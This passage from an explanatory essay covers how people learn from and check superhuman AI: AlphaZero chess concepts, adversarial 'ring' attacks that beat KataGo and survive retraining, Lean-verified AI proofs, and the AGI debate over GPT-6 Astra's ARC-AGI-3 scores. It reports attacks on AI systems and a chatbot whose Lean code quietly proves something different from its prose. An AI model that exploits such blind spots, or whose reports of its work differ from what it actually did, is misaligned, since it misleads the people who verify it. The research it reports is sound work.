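The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. The scores may have risen because the new puzzles were easier, or because the solutions simply taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule out the second explanation.

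One puzzle shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but Black's pawn move weakened the defences around the king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. Someone who sees this understands the sacrifice in the sense used here, because she can say what change on the board would make it a blunder.

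Nobody can yet say clearly what the concept is. The method finds weights and example positions but doesn't describe the concept in words. The researchers offer a rough description, about exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes, but admit that it may miss much of the idea and that it isn't obvious what the bishop puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and so may have learned to use it without anyone being able to state it clearly.

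The filters also made success more likely, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program could learn from a small number of examples. We can't tell from their results whether people could learn AlphaZero's harder ideas, or how much of its strength depends on them.

### A weakness that winning had hidden

AlphaGo's one loss to Lee was an early sign that a superior player can still make serious mistakes. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) recounts that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, until Lee played a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Six years later, researchers found a way to beat KataGo almost every time, which suggests that AlphaGo's mistake was not an isolated lapse.

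Researchers trained a second program to find ways to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that these attackers did not play strong Go. The most effective one got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

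KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as the researchers knew, none of them had exploited this weakness. Ordinary games hardly ever tested it, so people could not have detected it from KataGo's enormous lead over human players.

People understood the attack easily once they had seen it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can carry out the attack themselves and tell novices how to defend against it. Amateurs readily learn to judge ring-shaped groups correctly. A player who could not beat KataGo in a normal game can therefore use the attack to beat it, and can also explain its mistake.

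Teaching KataGo the same lesson has been surprisingly hard. Its developer added examples of the attack to its training, and the new version defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker to beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play. Another attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture.

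The researchers also trained KataGo for nine rounds against attackers that kept adapting to it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, still won 81% of its games against the retrained program when that program searched less deeply. They then built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never have to correct a mistake that both sides share. None of the three defences stopped the attacks in these 2024 tests, though later versions may be harder to beat.

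In an ordinary game, it is still sensible to trust a strong engine when it seems to have made a mistake. But a machine that is far better than people on average can fail badly in a situation that a child could learn to handle, and people may need another machine to find that situation.

### What makes games easier to learn from

Dean points out that Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. Both players can also see the whole board. A professional who tries one of KataGo's ideas finds out within hours whether she won, and can replay the position as often as she likes with different moves. A finance minister who follows a machine's advice on taxes can't run the same year again without it, so if the economy grows, she may never know whether the advice helped.

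The rules of Go also stay the same, so a lesson from a 2016 game is still valid today. Players have had ten years to catch up with ideas that AlphaGo found before the match. Wiener's worry that understanding may come too late is more serious in a field where the problems change every year.

The people who learned were also exceptional. Professional Go players and chess champions have spent most of their lives on one game and have strong reasons to study a better opponent. Their improvement is weak evidence of how much the general public would learn.

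Even the discovery of KataGo's blind spot depended on conditions that games provide. The researchers could copy the program, stop it from learning and attack it repeatedly, and each failed attack meant only a lost game. If a machine ran a country's power grid, nobody could safely look for its weaknesses by attacking the real grid until the power failed.

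## What happened when AI produced proofs that mathematicians could not follow?

In 2026 AI companies released proofs that people could confirm without reading them. A Go player can test a machine's idea by playing it, but mathematicians had usually checked proofs by reading them, so whoever confirmed a theorem also learned something about why it was true.

Computers had begun to separate proof from understanding long before AI produced proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that people devised the strategy and left only the tedious part to the computer.

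In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees studied the proof for four years and said they were only 99% sure of it. Hales then started a project to check every step by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

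### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Most recent projects of this kind use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A large part of Lean translates the code, including its shortcuts, into a very simple logical language, and a small part called the kernel checks each step of the translated proof.

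Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, and their sum as 2(a + b). The kernel confirms that each step follows from the definition of "even" and the laws of arithmetic. If she had typed 2ab instead of 2(a + b), the kernel would have rejected the proof. The result would be the same if a professor or an AI model had written the same code.

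A formal proof is usually much longer than an ordinary one, because it must include everything a human reader would fill in. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor may be very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why few theorems from that field exist in Lean. Authors can save some work by building on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

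The kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written it in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

Lean can't check whether the author has stated the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

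On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions that people should ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? A proof can pass all four checks without anybody knowing why the theorem is true.

### A disproof that people could read

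The first major AI proof of the year caused no such difficulty. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four pairs at distance 1, but arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. In a ten-by-ten grid, 180 pairs of neighbours are one step apart, a little under two per point. Erdős knew how to get more pairs per point from large grids, but he conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

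*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the model had found "an infinite family of examples" with a "polynomial improvement" over the best known arrangement. A polynomial improvement grows like a fixed power of the number of points. If the power were a tenth, the advantage would double each time the number of points increased 1,024-fold.

People could follow the model's proof, though they had to rewrite it to make it clear. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* calls the central insight elegant. It quotes Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to the same standard. A formal proof came later, so mathematicians understood the result before a computer had checked every step. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean,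 lists a formal version of 1.2 million lines among the events of July.

After OpenAI's announcement, a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, to reproduce the result. The mathematician knew that the conjecture was false and could point the model in the right direction, so this was not a fair repeat. But the public system may have had an ability that nobody had noticed because nobody had tested for it in the right way.

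### OpenAI's fluid proof and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can, within a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such singularities can occur.

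According to Gamburd, about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote his essay soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the full text.

Some AI-assisted proofs are easier to follow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent a year on the same problem with help from AI. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, recalled that Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of the pair's August result to him in a half-hour phone call.

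The Lean code does not show that OpenAI's written text is correct, because a chatbot can fix an error while translating a proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked a chatbot for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its code, which correctly proves the theorem but does not make the original proof correct.

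Their main example from OpenAI's paper is Lemma 8.6, one of the smaller results used to prove the theorem. The lemma can be pictured as a problem about a hilly landscape that repeats in both directions, like wallpaper. A function F records how steeply the ground rises or falls at each point for a walker crossing it in a fixed direction. The lemma reconstructs the landscape from F and limits how rough it can be.

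Mathematicians measure roughness with derivatives. The first derivative is a function's rate of change, the second is the rate of change of the first, and so on. Controlling the landscape's first m derivatives requires control of the first m + 4 derivatives of F in OpenAI's text, but m + 5 in the Lean code. For example, limiting just the landscape's height (m = 0) requires control of four derivatives of F in the text and five in the code.

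The number four comes from adding up the sizes of waves. Any landscape of this kind is a sum of waves with different frequencies. The ground hardly slopes when the walker moves almost along the crest of a wave, even a tall one, so reconstructing the landscape can magnify a wave of frequency k by an amount proportional to k. Controlling four derivatives of F guarantees that its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/k⁴, and the magnification turns this into 1/k³. The number of waves with a frequency near k is proportional to k, so together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k². The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is finite, as the lemma requires.

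The Lean proof requires a fifth derivative, which leaves 1/k⁴ instead of 1/k³. The sum is still finite, but the resulting bound on the height of the landscape is weaker. If F is a ripple that completes 100 cycles across the pattern, each derivative is about 628 times as large as the one before, so the Lean bound is about 628 times looser than the text's, apart from the constants in the two bounds.

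The weaker bound was evidently enough, since Lean accepted the proof of the main theorem. But Lean did not check Lemma 8.6 as written, although the outline above looks sound and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written argument is wrong. In another example, the code proves a different bound from the one in the text, using a different argument. Readers who turn to the 166 pages to learn why singularities form therefore have to check the reasoning themselves or trust OpenAI.

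Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare a particular lemma with particular code. Machines can help too. When the researchers asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it identified the missing derivative in less than four minutes.

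### Hundreds of papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of further results from an unreleased model. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, counts 722 papers, Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Alberto, in *Audience at a Magic Show*, mentions over 300 solutions. These figures may differ partly because a paper does not always correspond to one solved problem.

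According to Woit, OpenAI had applied the model to about 4,000 open problems with simple prompts. On any of these counts, most attempts did not lead to a result that OpenAI released. Of an earlier set of results, Marcus had complained in *Two critical updates re* that OpenAI gave "a numerator without a denominator", meaning the number of successes without the number of attempts.

Woit found the collection so disorganised that he scrolled through a long list of papers before realising it was only a fraction of the whole. He also reported, based on posts on X, that some of the proofs were wrong, but he gave no number, so we can't tell from his account how often the model made mistakes. He is a fierce critic of OpenAI, which he accuses of taking credit for solving problems without providing the understanding that makes them worth solving, but other readers could easily have contradicted him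 if he had misdescribed the state of the papers.

Some of the papers came with Lean proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of the proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". So one person with a computer could confirm the logic of proofs he could not follow. But this doesn't answer Buzzard's first question, because somebody who knows the subject still has to compare each formal statement with the problem mathematicians wanted to solve.

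Tao had anticipated the difficulty in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", meaning explaining, refereeing and publishing results and finding better proofs of them. He thought finding better proofs was the most valuable of these, because a result then gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Marcus reports that Tao also used the term "proof indigestion" for what happens when AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them.

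### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Six weeks later, mathematicians had an extreme case to understand. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis is, in effect, the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of where the zeta function equals zero.

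On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a four-page note announcing that he had proved it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Instead of a conventional paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. The code came in 175,187 files, and *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of them contained any comments.

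The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions, which he had published eight days before the release:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work behind it the year before, so Alpöge and Claude could not have chosen a version that was easier to prove.
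- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two programs compared the theorem in the code with the statement in Mathlib and found that they were identical.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The volunteers also guarded against deception by running the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, where any malicious code in the original files could not affect the result. As in an interactive proof, the result does not depend on the prover's honesty.

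The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the classical one to a family of related functions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks on the code, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that these included the generalised version for one important family, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five main theorems passed and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The joint statement confirms the wording of the classical theorem but not of the generalised ones.

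Experts were confident almost at once. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, said before the certification that he was 98 or 99% certain, but he warned that people must make sure a Lean proof proves what they want it to. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces the New York Times report of his remarks. Sutherland later told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was approximately zero.

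Hardly anybody had expected a proof so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi notes that Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement, and that forecasters on Metaculus had predicted about 2035. Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05%. People recognised the achievement within a day, but even those best placed to judge had badly underestimated the ability behind it.

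The proof was also the joint work of Alpöge and Claude, whom Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is strong evidence that together they could do something no one else had done in 167 years, but weaker evidence about what Claude could do without Alpöge, and weaker still about its ability outside mathematics.

### How much its author understood

Alpöge admitted that he had released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms as one such area. He wrote that he had chosen the general approach by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

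His note includes a clue to how the proof works. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting a root that occurs ten times as ten roots. So if every point we want to count is a tenfold root, there can be at most ten such points.

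Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. According to Alpöge, the new proof imitates one with a chain of "theta lifts", an operation from advanced number theory, in which each lift corresponds to one repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a calculation involving numbers up to X, which would mean 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

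He could therefore explain the chain's purpose and why its length was surprising, but not every part of the argument that used it. He understood far more of the proof than the chess novice understands of the engine's rook move, but less than mathematicians normally understand of the proofs they publish.

His note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said this had been a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By then several outlets had repeated the figure as fact, including Mint in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone with a large enough computer could check the theorem, but outsiders had to take Alpöge's word for the page count and were misled.

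### The dispute among mathematicians

The arguments had started with OpenAI's proof in September. Within a week of its announcement, 25 Fields medallists had published a declaration. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to presenting such work as progress in mathematics, and that other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession's attempt to protect itself.

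After Alpöge's release, the argument was mostly about what a proof is for. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that proofs are valued both for the certainty they give and for the understanding they impart. Alpöge's code provided certainty but very little understanding. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

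Some thought Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who called the release "garbled" and thought an intelligible account should have come first. Tao compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he also said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it.

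Others were more hopeful. Maynard told Nature that the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it properly. Tao himself noted that people could at least ask its human author about it.

Conrad's objection is partly fair, because Alpöge took the credit for the discovery and left much of the explaining to other people. But if he had kept the code private until he could explain all of it, other mathematicians might have waited months or years to learn that the hypothesis was true, and they could not have helped him understand the proof. The release did more harm if Tao is right that solving a famous problem this way removes the incentive to develop new ideas.

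On the same day, colleagues of Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, announced that he had been working on a rival proof for almost 12 years without AI. His draft ran to more than 900 pages, and he said it was not fit for submission. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it credible and without major gaps, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that substantive gaps remained. Unlike Alpöge's proof, which mathematicians knew was correct but could not yet read, Masullo's was readable but had not been confirmed.

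### From the first proof to a better one

Volunteers tried to shorten the code as soon as they had checked it. They found that the final argument used only 6.6% of it directly, while the rest built the tools the argument needed. When they removed everything the main theorem did not depend on, the code shrank by only about 8%, and the shortened version did not compile.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions that they had written with Claude:

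| Version | Files | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, whereas the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer, according to Jay. The 17-million-line proof available on 20 November was about 200 times as long as the compact version, so most of its length was not needed to prove the theorem.

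This partly answers a worry of Gamburd's. He expects AI companies to produce proofs that no person could follow in a lifetime, because training rewards models for satisfying the proof checker, not for being readable. But once a correct proof exists, people can ask a model to simplify it and use Lean to check that the result is still correct. Clarity is harder to measure than length, though, and a compact proof can be harder to read than a longer one, which is why Sernau's team released both.

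Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has done more to explain the ideas. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step account of the basic argument. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, if a whole number is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,024 and 1,024, it can only be zero. The proof combines these two requirements in a much more complicated setting, which leads to the square root in the hypothesis.

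Rubinstein wrote his account with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Other people have produced complete expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing, and by the end of November no independent reviewer had read either in full. As with OpenAI's Lemma 8.6, verifying the code in Lean does not show that the prose is right.

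The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, although its president, Martin Bridson, had called the announcement historic. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that, under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it before the institute will consider awarding the prize. The institute had been similarly careful in September, when it said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled".

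Mathematics is better prepared for such a result than almost any other field. The exact statement of the hypothesis was in a public library before the proof existed, the checkers were ready, and thousands of people had the training to study the code. Recognising and checking the proof therefore took about a day. Ten days later, mathematicians had an outline of the argument but were still working on the details.

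Extending the method may be the next test of whether mathematicians understand it. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a version for a wider class of functions. The code compiles, but it assumes three earlier theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that it states them correctly. Even if this version holds up, a machine's extension of the method would not show that people understand it. A mathematician who did understand the method could say in advance which functions it covers and at which step it would fail for the others.

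## Would the public and governments notice in time, and what follows if they do not?

Mathematicians recognised the Riemann proof within a day because they had long agreed on what counts as a proof. There is no such agreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. AGI is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. A machine that far exceeded it might be easier to recognise, as a modern chess engine is, but by then it could be too late to do much about it.

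### Moving the goalposts

People who work in AI have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this tendency is often reasonable. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overrated. Some people once thought a program would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. Deep Blue won with methods of little use outside chess, so its victory mostly showed that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo's victory more informative about AI because its methods were more general.

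The excuse that a machine only used a trick becomes weaker when the machine succeeds at many unrelated tasks. Suppose each task has an even chance of being solvable by a simple trick. If a machine does one task, a trick is a good explanation. If it does five, the chance that all five have tricks is only about 3%. But a company that announces five successes may have tried fifty tasks, of which about 25 would have tricks, so tricks could easily explain all five successes.

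### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's main argument is about how people react to signs of danger. In a 1968 experiment, students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not report it, even when the smoke made them cough. In related experiments, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Each student apparently tried to look calm while watching the others, who were doing the same.

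Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected any sign that AGI was near to be open to dispute until somebody had an AGI running.

Yudkowsky drew partly on the history of technology. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Two cases chosen for their irony don't show how often experts make this mistake, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues more convincingly that researchers tend to judge how far away AGI is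 by how hard their own work feels, and that work on the most advanced systems always feels hard. He once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything.

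By 2026 Yudkowsky's prediction looked about half right. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that talk of AGI had gone out of fashion after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. A year later, the heads of large companies were declaring that AGI had arrived, so people no longer had to worry about looking foolish if they said it was near. But people still disagreed, as Yudkowsky had expected they would even after the subject became respectable. His prediction is hard to test further because he made an exception for a running AGI, so if the system that caused the excitement is one, his prediction of silence does not apply to it.

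### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

That system was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had made a similar claim about other software in March, as TechSpot reported in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*.

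Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. On launch day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. A person in the first situation would have a notebook but no memory of what she had been thinking a moment ago. The choice of harness mattered far more than how much reasoning the testers allowed:

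| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its score is fairer for comparing models. The Provider Adapter score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since customers can use Astra with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. Neither score measures general intelligence. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it declined to call Astra AGI.

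News reports often left these details out. Many compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made this comparison too. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. A test can also make a system look worse than it is. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that Sol's score tripled when it could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations.

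Many experts rejected the claim that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought OpenAI's own definitions could not settle whether Astra was AGI. One requires a system to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which depends on what societies choose to pay for. Another requires it to be "generally smarter than humans", without saying which humans or at what. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

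Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Its example is Gary Marcus, who helped develop a definition of AGI but then turned to a list of ten requirements, some of them closer to superintelligence. If that is accurate, it looks like the AI effect. The charge does not fit ARC Prize, which said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize also acknowledged that it had been wrong to expect machines to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. Critics who set their standard before they see the result are much less likely to show the AI effect.

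The AGI label may also matter less than the argument suggests. OpenAI says Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems, and it limited access to the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A government can respond to these abilities without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

### What forecasters and the public expected

AI has often progressed faster than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which a panel of experts forecast AI's best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader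 commented below the article that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the leap was smaller than it looked.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

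But forecasters have sometimes been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a set of extremely hard maths problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

The spring panel also gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The answers are therefore partly forecasts of when the panel will recognise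 AGI, which could be some years after it arrives.

The public is divided on whether AI already thinks better than people. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a July 2026 survey of 1,110 US adult citizens, in which 33% thought AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29% thought it was worse and 25% saw no difference. People made sensible distinctions between tasks: 44% thought AI was better than people at factual questions and 18% thought it was worse, while for creativity 25% thought it was better and 37% thought it was worse.

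Respondents who said AI was better than them at thinking also outnumbered those who said it was worse. This counts against the idea that people can't bear to admit a machine is cleverer. But some answers clearly had more to do with politics than with AI. Democrats were more likely to rank AI above Republicans than above Democrats, and Republicans did the opposite.

Americans are also worried. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that by October, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. People can fear for their jobs without thinking that AI is cleverer than they are, so these figures don't measure whether the public recognises a greater intellect. But they don't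 suggest that the public is complacent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

The US government has done less about AI than most of its citizens want. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and said that technology leaders who met him in September had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In October, 67% of Americans disapproved of his approach to AI, and most people in both parties thought the federal government was not regulating it enough. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports a White House spokeswoman's reply that Trump was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers. The government has evidently noticed that AI is becoming more capable, since it wants to lead the world in superintelligence,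 but it disagrees with much of the public about how dangerous that is. Recognising AI's capabilities better would not necessarily change its policy.

### Noticing too late

Late recognition could lead to serious harm. A machine might gain an ability that the usual tests do not reveal, as happened on a small scale with Sol. Its makers may find out first, while outsiders go on judging it by its old scores. Meanwhile, hospitals and banks build the machine into their work, or other people obtain copies of it. By the time most people accept what it can do, withdrawing it would mean shutting down essential services, or would be impossible.

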